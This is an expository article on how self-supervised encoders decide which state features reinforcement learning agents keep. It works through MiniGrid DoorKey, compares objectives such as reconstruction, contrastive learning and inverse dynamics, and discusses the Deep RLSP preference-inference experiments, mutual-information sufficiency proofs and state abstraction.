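# Self-Supervised Features and Task Relevance in Reinforcement Learning

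## States, features, rewards and self-supervised objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. The agent usually receives raw input, such as a camera image or a grid of codes, rather than a list of facts about its surroundings. A neural network called an encoder compresses this input into a shorter vector of numbers, called features. Researchers often train the encoder by self-supervised learning, in which the training target is made from the data itself, without rewards or human labels. This method is appealing mainly because unlabelled experience is easy to collect. Its drawback is that the training target does not depend on the task the agent will later have to do.

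A driving agent can ignore the colour of buildings (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*), but it cannot navigate safely if its features omit the colour of the stoplight (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021, *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*). The buildings usually fill far more of the image, and an encoder trained without reward gets no direct signal about which colour matters.

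### The decision process

A *state* $s$ is a complete description of the environment at one moment: the next state depends on it and on the agent's action, and on nothing earlier. An *observation* $o$ is the part of the state that reaches the agent, and an *action* $a$ is one of the moves open to it. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reward* $r(s)$ is a number that the agent receives on arriving in a state, and the *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

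$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \, r(s_{t+k+1})$$

An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

A *feature function* $\phi$ maps a state to a short vector of numbers. A person can write it by hand, with entries such as "the agent holds the key", or an encoder can learn it. Much of the work on goals and transfer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these entries,

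$$r(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s),$$

where the weight vector $\theta$ records how much each feature is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this form restricts nothing so long as $\phi$ is free, because one can always make the reward itself one of the features. The restriction appears when $\phi$ comes first and the reward later, which is exactly the order of events when a self-supervised encoder supplies $\phi$. One escape is to give every state its own entry in $\phi$. Every reward is then linear, but $\theta$ has as many weights as there are states, and learning about one state teaches nothing about its neighbours.

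An encoder $e$ takes observations, not states, as input. If $\Omega$ is the function that maps a state to an observation, the learned feature function is $\phi(s) = e(\Omega(s))$. No training objective can recover state information that $\Omega$ leaves out, unless the encoder takes a history of observations instead of a single one.

### DoorKey

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid, a library of small two-dimensional gridworlds. Each tile is empty or holds one object, such as a wall, a key, a door or a goal square. In the DoorKey task, a wall with a locked door divides the grid in two. The agent must pick up the key, unlock the door and reach a green goal square on the other side.

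MiniGrid has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door) and done. "Drop" and "done" have no use in the Door Key task, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Door Key*. The default image observation is a 7×7×3 array that describes each tile in the 7×7 block in front of the agent with three integers: object type, colour and door state (0 for open, 1 for closed, 2 for locked). The agent also receives its heading and a line of text, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". It cannot see through walls or closed doors, as *RIDE* (2020) notes.

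An agent that reaches the goal receives a reward of $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{steps allowed})$, and one that fails receives 0. An agent that finishes in half the allowed steps therefore gets 0.55. This reward depends on the number of steps taken as well as on the grid. For simplicity, we treat it as 1 on the goal square and 0 elsewhere, and use the discount factor to favour speed. This simplification does not affect what follows.

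The observation and the state differ even in this small world. MiniGrid offers an optional observation of the whole grid, and Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* shows that the agent's tile records its type, colour and heading but nothing about what it carries. An encoder can still learn to infer that the agent has the key, but only from the fact that the only key is missing from the grid. In the key-and-door gridworld of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent observes directly whether it has collected the key. So two experiments on what looks like the same task can differ in whether the agent directly observes that it has the key, which is the fact a reader wants to find in the features.

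### What each objective keeps

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, by Chen, Toyer and colleagues, gives a useful way to compare self-supervised objectives by their *context* and *target*. The encoder turns the context into features, which must help to predict or recognise the target. The choice of context and target largely determines what information the features retain.

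**Reconstruction.** Here the context and the target are the same observation. An autoencoder adds a second network, the decoder $d$, which rebuilds the observation from the features, and the loss is the error of the copy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert o - d(e(o)) \rVert^2$$

This sum weights every number in the observation equally, so training favors features that account for most of the variation. The whole-grid observation of the 8×8 DoorKey contains 192 numbers, and unlocking the door changes one of them. Echchahed and Castro note more generally that when the relevant features occupy a small part of an observation full of irrelevant detail, the model may preserve that detail instead. The 7×7 view is somewhat better because an open door also reveals the tiles behind it.

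A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single feature vector with a probability distribution $q(z \mid o)$ over feature vectors $z$, and charges for any departure from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid o)}\left[-\log p(o \mid z)\right] + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid o) \,\Vert\, p(z)\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$; larger values give the β-VAE, which researchers use to encourage separate factors, such as an object's colour and its position, to appear in separate features. The KL term penalizes the encoder for keeping information about the input. Keeping the state of the door lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the weighted KL term. Because the door affects only one number in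 192, a large $\beta$ can make the penalty larger than the reduction in error, which favours discarding the door's state.

**Contrastive learning.** The encoder now has to recognise the right target among wrong ones. Given $K$ pairs of contexts $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, the InfoNCE loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp f(x_i, y_i)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} \exp f(x_i, y_j)}\right]$$

where $f$ scores how well the features of two inputs match. In the method called SimCLR, the pair consists of two altered copies of one observation. In temporal contrastive predictive coding it is an observation and its successor. Either way the encoder keeps whatever separates the true partner from the others in the batch, and it can stop there. If every episode has a fresh layout and the batch mixes many episodes, the position of the walls may identify the partner without any help from the door. The alterations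 matter as well. Random colour shifts teach an encoder to ignore colour, which does no harm in DoorKey with its single key. But a MiniGrid key opens a door of its own colour, as *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) explains, and in a grid with several doors the same training would remove something the agent needs.

**Prediction of the next latent state.** "Latent" means that the target is the feature vector of the next observation and not the observation itself. A predictor $f$ takes the current features and the action:

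$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(e(o_t), a_t) - \bar e(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The bar marks a copy of the encoder, often a slow-moving average of it, through which no gradients flow. Some safeguard of this kind is needed because an encoder that maps every observation to the same vector makes prediction perfect without learning anything. The objective favours information that helps predict the next features. For example, the encoder is likely to represent whether a door is open, which determines whether a step forward moves the agent, and whether the agent holds a key, which determines whether "toggle" does anything. However, the encoder also produces the target, so it can lower the loss by discarding information that is hard to predict. This usefully removes random noise, but it may also remove rare events.

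**Inverse dynamics.** The context is a pair of successive observations and the target is the action between them:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log g(a_t \mid e(o_t), e(o_{t+1}))\right]$$

The network $g$ outputs a probability for each action. Training encourages the encoder to keep whatever an action changes within one step, such as the agent's position and heading, whether a key has been picked up, or whether a door is open. It gives little encouragement to keep the position of the goal square, which no action moves. In a version of DoorKey where the goal square moves between episodes, an encoder could achieve a low loss without encoding where the agent needs to go. Rakelly and colleagues prove that inverse dynamics is one of the objectives that can lose information an optimal policy needs.

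All these losses are averages over a dataset, so the behaviour that produced the data also shapes the features. The Farama Foundation describes DoorKey as difficult for classical algorithms because its reward is sparse. An agent that acts at random will seldom carry the key to the door, so its data will contain few open doors. Something that appears in very few frames contributes almost nothing to the average loss under any of these objectives.

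### Successor features and the linear probe

One common use of $\phi$ is to evaluate many rewards without learning each from scratch. The *successor features* of a policy are the expected discounted sum of the features it will meet:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \phi(s_{t+k+1}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

Substituting the linear reward into the definition of the return and taking $\theta$ outside the expectation gives the action value $Q^\pi(s,a) = \theta^\top \psi^\pi(s,a)$. This separates the dynamics, which are captured by $\psi^\pi$, from the reward, which is captured by $\theta$. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) illustrates successor features with a grid of coloured tiles and a policy that always moves left. The successor features look like the original colours smeared to the right, with the smear stopping at walls.

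As an example, take an episode of 5×5 DoorKey and let $\phi$ have three hand-specified entries: the agent holds the key, the door is open, and the agent is on the goal square. Suppose the agent has the key after step 3, opens the door at step 5 and reaches the goal at step 9, still holding the key, and the episode ends there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sums of the three features from the start are about 4.23, 2.69 and 0.43. The DoorKey reward has $\theta = (0, 0, 1)$, so this behaviour is worth 0.43. If the reward is instead 1 for each step spent holding the key, $\theta = (1, 0, 0)$ and the same behaviour is worth 4.23. If each step with the door open gives −1 and the goal still gives 1, $\theta = (0, -1, 1)$ and the value is −2.26. None of these evaluations needs another run in the environment.

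Evaluating an old policy under a new reward does not give the best policy for that reward. Barreto and colleagues choose, in each state, the action with the highest value under any policy in a stored set, and prove that with exact values the result is at least as good as every policy in the set. Later methods learn successor features for a family of policies, with one policy for each weight vector. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) state in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that, if the learning is exact, the method returns an optimal policy for every reward in the linear span of $\phi$, that is, every reward of the form $\theta^\top\phi(s)$. The guarantee does not cover rewards outside the span. They add that in most work on transfer, people had either written the basic features by hand or learned them with some knowledge of the later tasks. A self-supervised encoder learns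 its features without hand design or knowledge of those tasks.

$\phi$ is used in two different ways, and this ambiguity causes problems later. The guarantee only requires $\phi$ to express the rewards of states, so the network that computes $\psi$ can still take the full state as input and use information that $\phi$ omits, such as the presence of a key. Elsewhere, researchers give the policy only $\phi$ as input, so the agent's decisions cannot depend on anything $\phi$ omits.

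A *linear probe* tests what a learned $\phi$ contains. The experimenter freezes the encoder, takes the true value of some property from the simulator, such as whether the door is open, and fits a small classifier on the features:

$$\hat p(\text{open} \mid s) = \sigma\left(v^\top \phi(s) + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and only $v$ and $b$ change during training. Accuracy on new states is informative only when compared with a baseline. If the door is locked in 90% of frames, a probe that always predicts "locked" is 90% accurate. Accuracy above the baseline shows that the property is present in the features, but it doesn't show that any policy uses it.

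The probe resembles the linear reward, but representing a reward exactly is a stronger requirement than classifying states perfectly. A classifier is perfect if its score always falls on the correct side of a threshold. To represent a reward that is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum must equal exactly 1 or 0 in each case.

### Three meanings of "task-relevant"

When papers call a feature task-relevant, or a representation good enough for a task, they can mean at least three things, and they do not always specify which.

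Rakelly and colleagues call a representation $\pi^*$-sufficient for a reward if it *aliases* two states, meaning it gives them the same features, only when the optimal policy is the same in both. They also define a stricter condition, $Q^*$-sufficiency, under which aliased states must have the same optimal value for every action. The stricter condition matters for training because a representation can be sufficient to express the optimal policy but not for an agent to learn it by trial and error.

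An encoder is *sufficient for a class of rewards* if the same conditions hold for every reward in the class. The class might contain two rewards, every reward in the span of some $\phi$, or every possible reward. A claim that an encoder is sufficient is incomplete without a stated class.

Features $\phi$ can be sufficient to express the goal that an observer is trying to infer from an agent's behavior. The observer usually searches over weight vectors $\theta$, and this search can return the true reward $r^*$ only if some $\theta$ satisfies $r^*(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. This condition does not involve actions.

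In DoorKey, the features needed to state the goal differ from those needed to reach it. The goal check in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) only compares the agent's location with that of the goal square. Stating the goal therefore doesn't require the feature "the agent holds the key", but reaching it does, because an agent facing the locked door should toggle the door if it has the key and turn back if it does not. The feature "the agent is on the goal square" fully states the goal but doesn't help the agent choose its next move.

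The table applies the three tests to whole feature functions, assuming that $\phi$ is the policy's only input. The class of rewards in the third column consists of the DoorKey reward and a reward for reaching the goal square while holding the key.

| Feature function | Enough to act in DoorKey? | Enough for both rewards in the class? | Can $\theta^\top\phi$ equal the DoorKey reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
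| One entry: the agent is on the goal square | No | No | Yes |
| One entry per state, except that once the agent is through the door, "key in hand" and "key left in the first room" share an entry | Yes | No | Yes |
| The raw state as numbers: coordinates of agent and key, heading, door code | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row fails on the class because an agent that has left the key behind must go back for it under one reward but not under the other. The third row, raw coordinates, is perhaps the least expected. Raw coordinates lose no information, and a flexible enough policy network can act optimally on them for any reward. But a weighted sum of two coordinates is a tilted plane, which cannot be 1 on a single tile and 0 on all the rest. If the goal is in the far corner, a reward that rises with both coordinates would still draw an agent there, so an observer could mistake it for the true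 reward. If the goal is in the middle of a room, no weighted sum would draw the agent to it, because a plane over a rectangular room always has a highest point on the edge.

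## A documented case: doors that are only locations

A weighted sum of raw coordinates cannot single out one tile in the middle of a room for reward, even though the coordinates give the agent's exact position. A similar difficulty arose with Deep RLSP, a method for inferring what someone wants, presented in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used a self-supervised encoder in their main experiments but left it out in gridworlds because they expected it to miss the features that mattered there.

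Deep RLSP extends an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced RLSP and built these gridworlds in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

### Inferring a preference from an intact vase

Most methods for inferring goals start from a record of someone's behaviour, but RLSP needs only a single state, that of the environment when a robot starts work. People have usually been acting there for some time, so that state already reflects some of what they want.

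In the standard example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest route. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) argues that the intact vase suggests she took care to avoid it. She would have broken it if she had wanted it broken, and would probably have knocked it over at some point while walking about if she had not cared. The carpet offers no such evidence, because the room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

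The strength of this evidence depends on how much opportunity Alice had to break the vase. Shah and colleagues also built a room where the vase stands far from any route she would plausibly have taken. When RLSP had her exact starting point, it gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. When they replaced the known starting point with a uniform distribution over all states, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

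RLSP requires a model of how Alice chooses, a model of how the environment works, and a feature function $\phi$. It treats Alice as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. Shah and colleagues call the known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic assumptions, which they made to demonstrate the idea.

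### The room and its features

The room's feature function counts broken vases, records whether the agent is standing on a carpet, and has one entry for each door location. Alice's instruction becomes a reward with weight 1 on the purple door and 0 on everything else. The true reward adds a weight of −1 on broken vases.

A small example with invented distances shows the effect of the missing weight. The robot has ten steps and earns 1 for each step it ends at the door. If it goes through the vase, it reaches the door at step 4, stays there, and earns 7. If it goes around, it arrives at step 6 and earns 5. The instructed reward therefore favours breaking the vase. A penalty of 1 for each step on which the vase is broken would apply nine times on the direct route, which breaks the vase at step 2. That route's total would fall from 7 to −2, while the detour would still earn 5. Any penalty above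 2/9 per step would make the detour better.

With the predefined features, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot went around the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because the routes to the top door usually cross one. This was a false inference from a handful of possible routes, and the weight moved close to zero when Shah and colleagues stopped giving the algorithm Alice's starting position.

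### Simulating backwards and forwards

Let $s_0$ be the observed state and $\tau$ a possible history of $T$ steps that ends in it. As before, the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(s)$. RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable, after adding up every history that could have produced it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The gradient of the logarithm of this sum is an average over histories, in which each history counts in proportion to its probability given $s_0$:

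$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)\right]$$

The term inside the brackets is the usual gradient for inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann-rational person. It equals the features in the history minus the features that someone with reward weights $\theta$ would be expected to collect from the same starting point. A random environment adds a correction for luck, which Lindner and colleagues drop because it averages to zero and takes a lot of computation.

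In a small gridworld, dynamic programming can handle all histories exactly. Deep RLSP instead samples them, using two learned models. An *inverse policy* takes a state and predicts the action that led to it, and an *inverse environment dynamics* model takes a state and the preceding action and predicts the state before. Alternating between the two produces a trajectory that runs backwards from $s_0$. The gradient estimate is then

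$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward from } s_{-T}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s'_t)\right]\right]$$

Suppose Alice herself made the ten-step trip from the example, and in the observed state she is at the door and the vase is intact. Let $\phi$ have two entries, "at the door" and "vase broken", and start from the guess that she cares only about the door, $\theta = (1, 0)$. To simplify the arithmetic, let each simulation follow a single route instead of a random mixture.

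1. Simulate backwards from the observed state. Every history must end with an intact vase, so Alice went around it. The feature counts are (5, 0).
2. Simulate forwards from where that history began. An agent with weights (1, 0) goes through the vase, and the counts are (7, 9).
3. Subtract the forward counts from the backward counts. The difference is (−2, −9).

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.8, −0.9). The direct route is now worth 5.6 − 8.1 = −2.5 and the detour is worth 4, so the next forward simulation goes around the vase. Its counts match those from the backward simulation, so the gradient is zero.

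The same example shows what happens when $\phi$ lacks an entry. Without "vase broken", the only difference left is 5 steps at the door against 7, so the algorithm can only lower the weight on the door, wrongly treating Alice's detour as a sign of weak interest in getting there. Without "at the door", the algorithm can still learn to penalise broken vases, but it cannot learn from Alice's behaviour that the door is worth reaching. The robot could still obey an instruction to go to the purple door, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, one can add the instructed reward to the inferred one even when the two use different features.

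### Why $\phi$ could not come from the same gradient

An obvious alternative is to replace the weighted sum with a neural network and let the gradient shape its features. Lindner and colleagues rejected this because the gradient comes from a single state, which holds too little information to determine what the features should be. The network could settle on the reward

$$R(s) = \mathbb{1}[s = s_0],$$

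which is 1 in the observed state and 0 everywhere else. This reward explains the evidence very well, since someone who wanted exactly that state would try to end up in it. But it treats the vase and every irrelevant detail of the room alike. A robot that maximised it would try to keep everything exactly as it found it.

A short, fixed $\phi$ prevents this collapse as long as no weighted sum of its entries can single out $s_0$. Giving every state its own entry, as described earlier, would bring the problem back, because the algorithm could put all the weight on the entry for $s_0$. Deep RLSP therefore needs a $\phi$ that cannot express "be in the observed state" but can express what the person wants. In the original gridworlds, a person chose entries that met both requirements. Lindner and colleagues wanted to learn $\phi$ instead, using an encoder trained in advance by self-supervised learning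 on other data from the same environment.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Lindner and colleagues first tested Deep RLSP on the gridworlds that Shah and colleagues had built. They skipped feature learning and used each environment's predefined feature function, because they did not expect self-supervised learning to find the necessary features in such stylised worlds. Their example is the room with the vase, where the two door features are "just particular locations" and nothing about them would lead an encoder to treat them as important.

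They argued this point but did not test it. They report no run with learned features in the appendix on the gridworlds, and their list of failed variants covers only the experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The evidence here is therefore the judgement of the people who built the method, which is weaker than a failed experiment would be. But their judgement is well founded for the doors, for reasons given below.

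With the predefined features, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour from one state in every environment where exact RLSP had done so. The suite covers a range of inferences:

- **Room with vase.** The robot reached the purple door without breaking the vase.
- **Toy train.** A train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot avoided both the train and the vase. In the earlier RLSP experiments, $\phi$ had an entry for each position of the train, and the algorithm correctly put no weight on any of them, because the train moves whatever Alice does.
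- **Batteries.** The history starts with two batteries and ends with one, and the train is still running. The robot learned to put a battery in the train, although this uses the battery up.
- **Apples.** The observed state has apples in a basket, and the instructed reward is zero. The robot learned to go on collecting them.
- **Far-away vase.** Here the intact vase is weak evidence, and Deep RLSP correctly inferred nothing significant about it.

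The tests were fairly easy in one respect, because a method did not have to get the overall size of its reward right. Lindner and colleagues combined the inferred reward with the instructed one by raising the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed, and then checked whether that first change was the right one.

They compared Deep RLSP with a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which ignores the past. It assumes that the observed state is a good one and rewards states with similar features:

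$$\theta = \frac{\phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert}$$

AverageFeatures failed on several gridworlds. In the batteries world, the inferred reward favoured leaving batteries unused. In the apples world, $\phi$ has an entry for each location of the agent, so the method also rewarded staying near the starting place, and the robot neglected the farthest tree. In the room with the vase, the method failed because of how the feature was coded. The feature counts broken vases, and the observed state has none, so the method gives it a weight of zero. Lindner and colleagues note that counting *unbroken* vases instead would probably have produced the right behaviour. So even when a person includes the right property, the way they encode it as a number can affect the result.

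### What happened in MuJoCo

The self-supervised features appear in the MuJoCo experiments, where the tasks are to balance a pendulum, make a two-legged "half-cheetah" run forwards or backwards, and make a one-legged "hopper" move forwards. Lindner and colleagues trained the encoder, a variational autoencoder with 30 latent features, on 100 rollouts (recorded runs) of a random policy.

For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. They gave Deep RLSP these states but not the reward, trained a new policy on the reward it inferred, and scored that policy on the true reward. They also ran GAIL, an imitation method that received the action and the next state along with each state. The table gives the average return over three runs for 1, 10 and 50 states,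 in that order.

| Task | SAC on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1000 / 1000 / 1000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4591 / 6917 / 6078 | 6466 / 6245 / 4504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5730 / 7917 / 7588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the episode | 3274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
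| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3363 | 1850 / 2998 / 1667 | 2537 / 3103 / 2078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

The two hopper rows show scores for the same policies with and without termination. Deep RLSP's hopper jumped but often fell, which ended the episode and reduced its return. GAIL's hopper stood still or toppled slowly, so its episodes lasted longer. Lindner and colleagues added the version without termination to remove this bias.

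AverageFeatures has a higher mean than Deep RLSP in 9 of the 15 comparisons, but many of these gaps are within the noise. With one state of the cheetah running forwards, for example, AverageFeatures averaged 6466 and Deep RLSP 4591, with standard errors of 3343 and 2073. AverageFeatures was clearly better at running backwards. With 10 states, it scored 12,829 against 7917, with standard errors of 651 and 249, and came within about 4% of the policy trained on the true reward.

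This is because a single state contains a great deal of information about running. Lindner and Shah (2021) explain in *Learning what to do by simulating the past* that a MuJoCo state contains velocities as well as joint positions. A snapshot of a cheetah at full speed therefore includes its direction and speed. A reward for resembling that snapshot encourages the cheetah to run, so inferring the past adds little.

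The simulated past mattered more for behaviours that are harder to summarise. Lindner and colleagues also tested Deep RLSP on two cheetah skills, balancing on the front leg and moving in big leaps, which another algorithm had discovered without a reward. Deep RLSP learned a somewhat erratic version of the balancing from one state and matched the leaps relatively closely from 50 states. The policies from AverageFeatures resembled neither skill. These comparisons are based on watching videos, because there was no true reward to measure performance. An attempt to measure the similarity with a classifier was inconclusive.

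### How much these runs say about learned features

The cheetah and hopper results show that self-supervised features can support goal inference. They are a weak test of whether such features select task-relevant information, because the encoder had little need to discard information. It had 30 latent features, more than the number of input values, so it had room to keep everything. Lindner and colleagues also reduced the weight on the KL term to 0.001 because the standard weight appeared to regularise too strongly, and the smaller weight gave much better reconstructions. The input was also a compact list of positions and velocities, with no image background or other distractors.

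The pendulum comes closer to a case where the important states are hard to learn about. In random rollouts it falls over almost at once, so the inverse dynamics model never learned what a balanced pendulum looks like. For this task only, Lindner and colleagues added rollouts from an expert policy that balanced the pendulum, and they trained the encoder on the same dataset. The training data therefore contained many examples of the behaviour that Deep RLSP had to infer. Such examples would not usually be available when the goal is unknown.

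Even with this help, the pendulum results were unreliable. The standard errors were 299, 333 and 331, almost as large as the means. With three runs and no negative returns, this can only happen if one run accounts for nearly all the reward, so each average of around 300 appears to come from one successful run and two failed ones.

Lindner and colleagues also tried updating the encoder during goal inference, using the new trajectories the algorithm generated. This did not improve the results and sometimes made them significantly worse. They suspected that $\phi$ was changing too much and that the other models were losing what they had learned. Lindner and Shah doubted that their simple approach to learning features and inverse models would work in much bigger environments or in real-world robotics, though they hoped better models would help.

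### Two kinds of door

A better encoder of the same kind would not solve the problem with the gridworld doors. In these gridworlds the door is only a location, so if the purple door moved to another cell, a random policy would visit the same cells as often as before, and every action would have the same effect. Because the dataset would not change, an encoder trained on it has no information about which cell is the door, whether its objective is reconstruction, contrastive learning, latent prediction or inverse dynamics. It could have an entry for "at the purple door" only by chance, or by having an entry for every cell.

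The encoder would probably still keep the agent's position, since position varies constantly in random rollouts and most objectives would favor keeping it. But as with raw coordinates, there might be no weighted sum of the features that is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, and Deep RLSP needs one to give the door its own weight. A nonlinear reward could pick out the door from the coordinates, but with only one observed state, it could just as easily pick out $s_0$.

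The argument depends on the source of the data. Lindner and colleagues mention human play as another possible source. People walk to doors, so their data would contain more visits to the door's cell, and the encoder might represent that part of the room in more detail. But a narrow passage could get just as many visits even if no one wanted to be there.

The purple door is special because Alice cares about it, which is a fact about Alice. Later work on robots makes a similar point. Peng, Bobu and colleagues observe that the right abstraction of a scene also depends on the user's preferences, and *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) notes that a visual reward must compare features in the user's representation, which the robot does not know.

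By contrast, moving the locked door in DoorKey changes both the observations and what the agent can do, whether or not anyone wants to go through it. Even an unlocked door has some of these effects. In the Farama Foundation's *Multi Room*, the agent crosses a chain of rooms to reach a goal, and it needs "toggle" to open the doors, though "pick up" has no use.

The green goal square falls between these cases. Moving it changes the observation, but stepping onto it works like stepping onto any empty tile until the episode ends.

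A self-supervised encoder can learn about a locked door from its appearance and its effects, provided that they show up in the data.

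## What can be proved about the information an objective keeps

An encoder can learn about a locked door from the door's effects, but the training objective determines whether it must. Rakelly and colleagues call an objective sufficient only if *every* representation that maximises it is sufficient, for every reward that depends on the state. An objective that fails this worst-case test may still produce good features, but it does not guarantee them.

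### Three objectives

The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, then

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Let $S_t$ be the state, $Z_t$ its features and $A_t$ the action. Rakelly and colleagues analyse three objectives:

$$J_{\text{fwd}} = I(Z_{t+1};\, Z_t, A_t) \qquad J_{\text{state}} = I(Z_{t+k};\, Z_t) \qquad J_{\text{inv}} = I(A_t;\, Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$$

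The first, forward information, is an idealised form of latent prediction with actions. The second leaves out the action, as temporal contrastive methods often do. The third is an idealised form of inverse dynamics.

They prove that forward information is sufficient. The core of the argument is that features computed from a state cannot contain more information than the state does:

$$I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) \;\le\; I(S_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) \;\le\; I(S_{t+1}; S_t, A_t)$$

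An encoder that copies the state reaches the upper limit, so any encoder that maximises $J_{\text{fwd}}$ must reach it too. Equality on the right means that, given the features and the action, the full state adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. Two states with the same features therefore have the same distribution over next states under every action. Because the reward depends only on the states the agent reaches, each action has the same optimal value in both states, so the features are $Q^*$-sufficient.

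The proof assumes that the data cover every state and action and that the networks can fit any distribution exactly. These conditions are favourable, so an objective that fails under them has no guarantee under realistic ones.

The state-only objective fails in a counterexample where the agent can reach the same two next states from $s_0$ and from $s_3$, but with the actions swapped. Under a random policy, the two next states are equally likely from both, so an encoder can merge $s_0$ and $s_3$ without losing any information about what comes next. But only one of the next states earns a reward, and an agent that cannot tell $s_0$ from $s_3$ does not know which action leads to it. Planning with the merged states gives a return of 0.5 instead of 1.0.

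The example for inverse information is a car that can stop or go at a traffic light. The views before and after the action show whether the car moved, whatever the colour of the light, so merging "red" with "green" loses no information about the action. The return again falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Also training the features to predict the current reward does not help, because the reward is the same in both states until the car acts.

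### The catcher game

Rakelly and colleagues tested these results in *catcher*, a video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions from a uniformly random policy and trained an encoder to turn each 64×64 image into 256 numbers. They then froze the encoder and trained an agent on its features, with five random seeds per objective.

The paddle does not affect the fruit, so the encoder can maximize inverse information without tracking the fruit. As expected, a decoder trained on these features located the fruit poorly, and the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower return. Training the encoder on data from an optimal policy did not fix this.

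A second version of the game adds a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. One action sets the gripper's position, so its current position doesn't help predict its future position unless the action is known. Features trained with the state-only objective predicted the gripper's position about as accurately as chance, and the agent could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Features trained with forward information worked well in both games.

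Adding a background of ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step, widened the gap between the objectives. Rakelly and colleagues warn that forward information could also have problems with a more complex moving background, because an encoder with limited capacity might track the background instead of the fruit.

In the inverse-information test, Rakelly and colleagues made failure more likely by penalizing information about the image as strongly as they could without worsening the prediction of actions. Without this penalty, the encoder could have kept the whole image, including the fruit. The test therefore shows that information about the fruit is unnecessary for the objective, not that every encoder trained this way will lose it.

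### A ladder of abstractions

An encoder that merges states is a form of *state abstraction*. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared several kinds in 2006, and *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to agents that see only part of the state. The table lists conditions from strictest to loosest, so a representation that meets one also meets those below it. The first three conditions come from Ni and colleagues, and the last is the $\pi^*$-sufficiency of Rakelly and colleagues.

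| Level | Two states may share features only if they have | Example of states it can merge |
|---|---|---|
| Observation-predictive | the same expected reward and next observations for every action | Two views that differ only in noise redrawn at each step |
| Self-predictive, or *bisimulation* | the same expected reward and next features for every action | A yellow key with a yellow door, and a blue key with a blue door |
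| $Q^*$-irrelevance | the same optimal value for every action | With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.9 now, and a reward of 1 one step later |
| $\pi^*$-sufficiency | the same optimal action | Once through the door, key in hand and key left behind |

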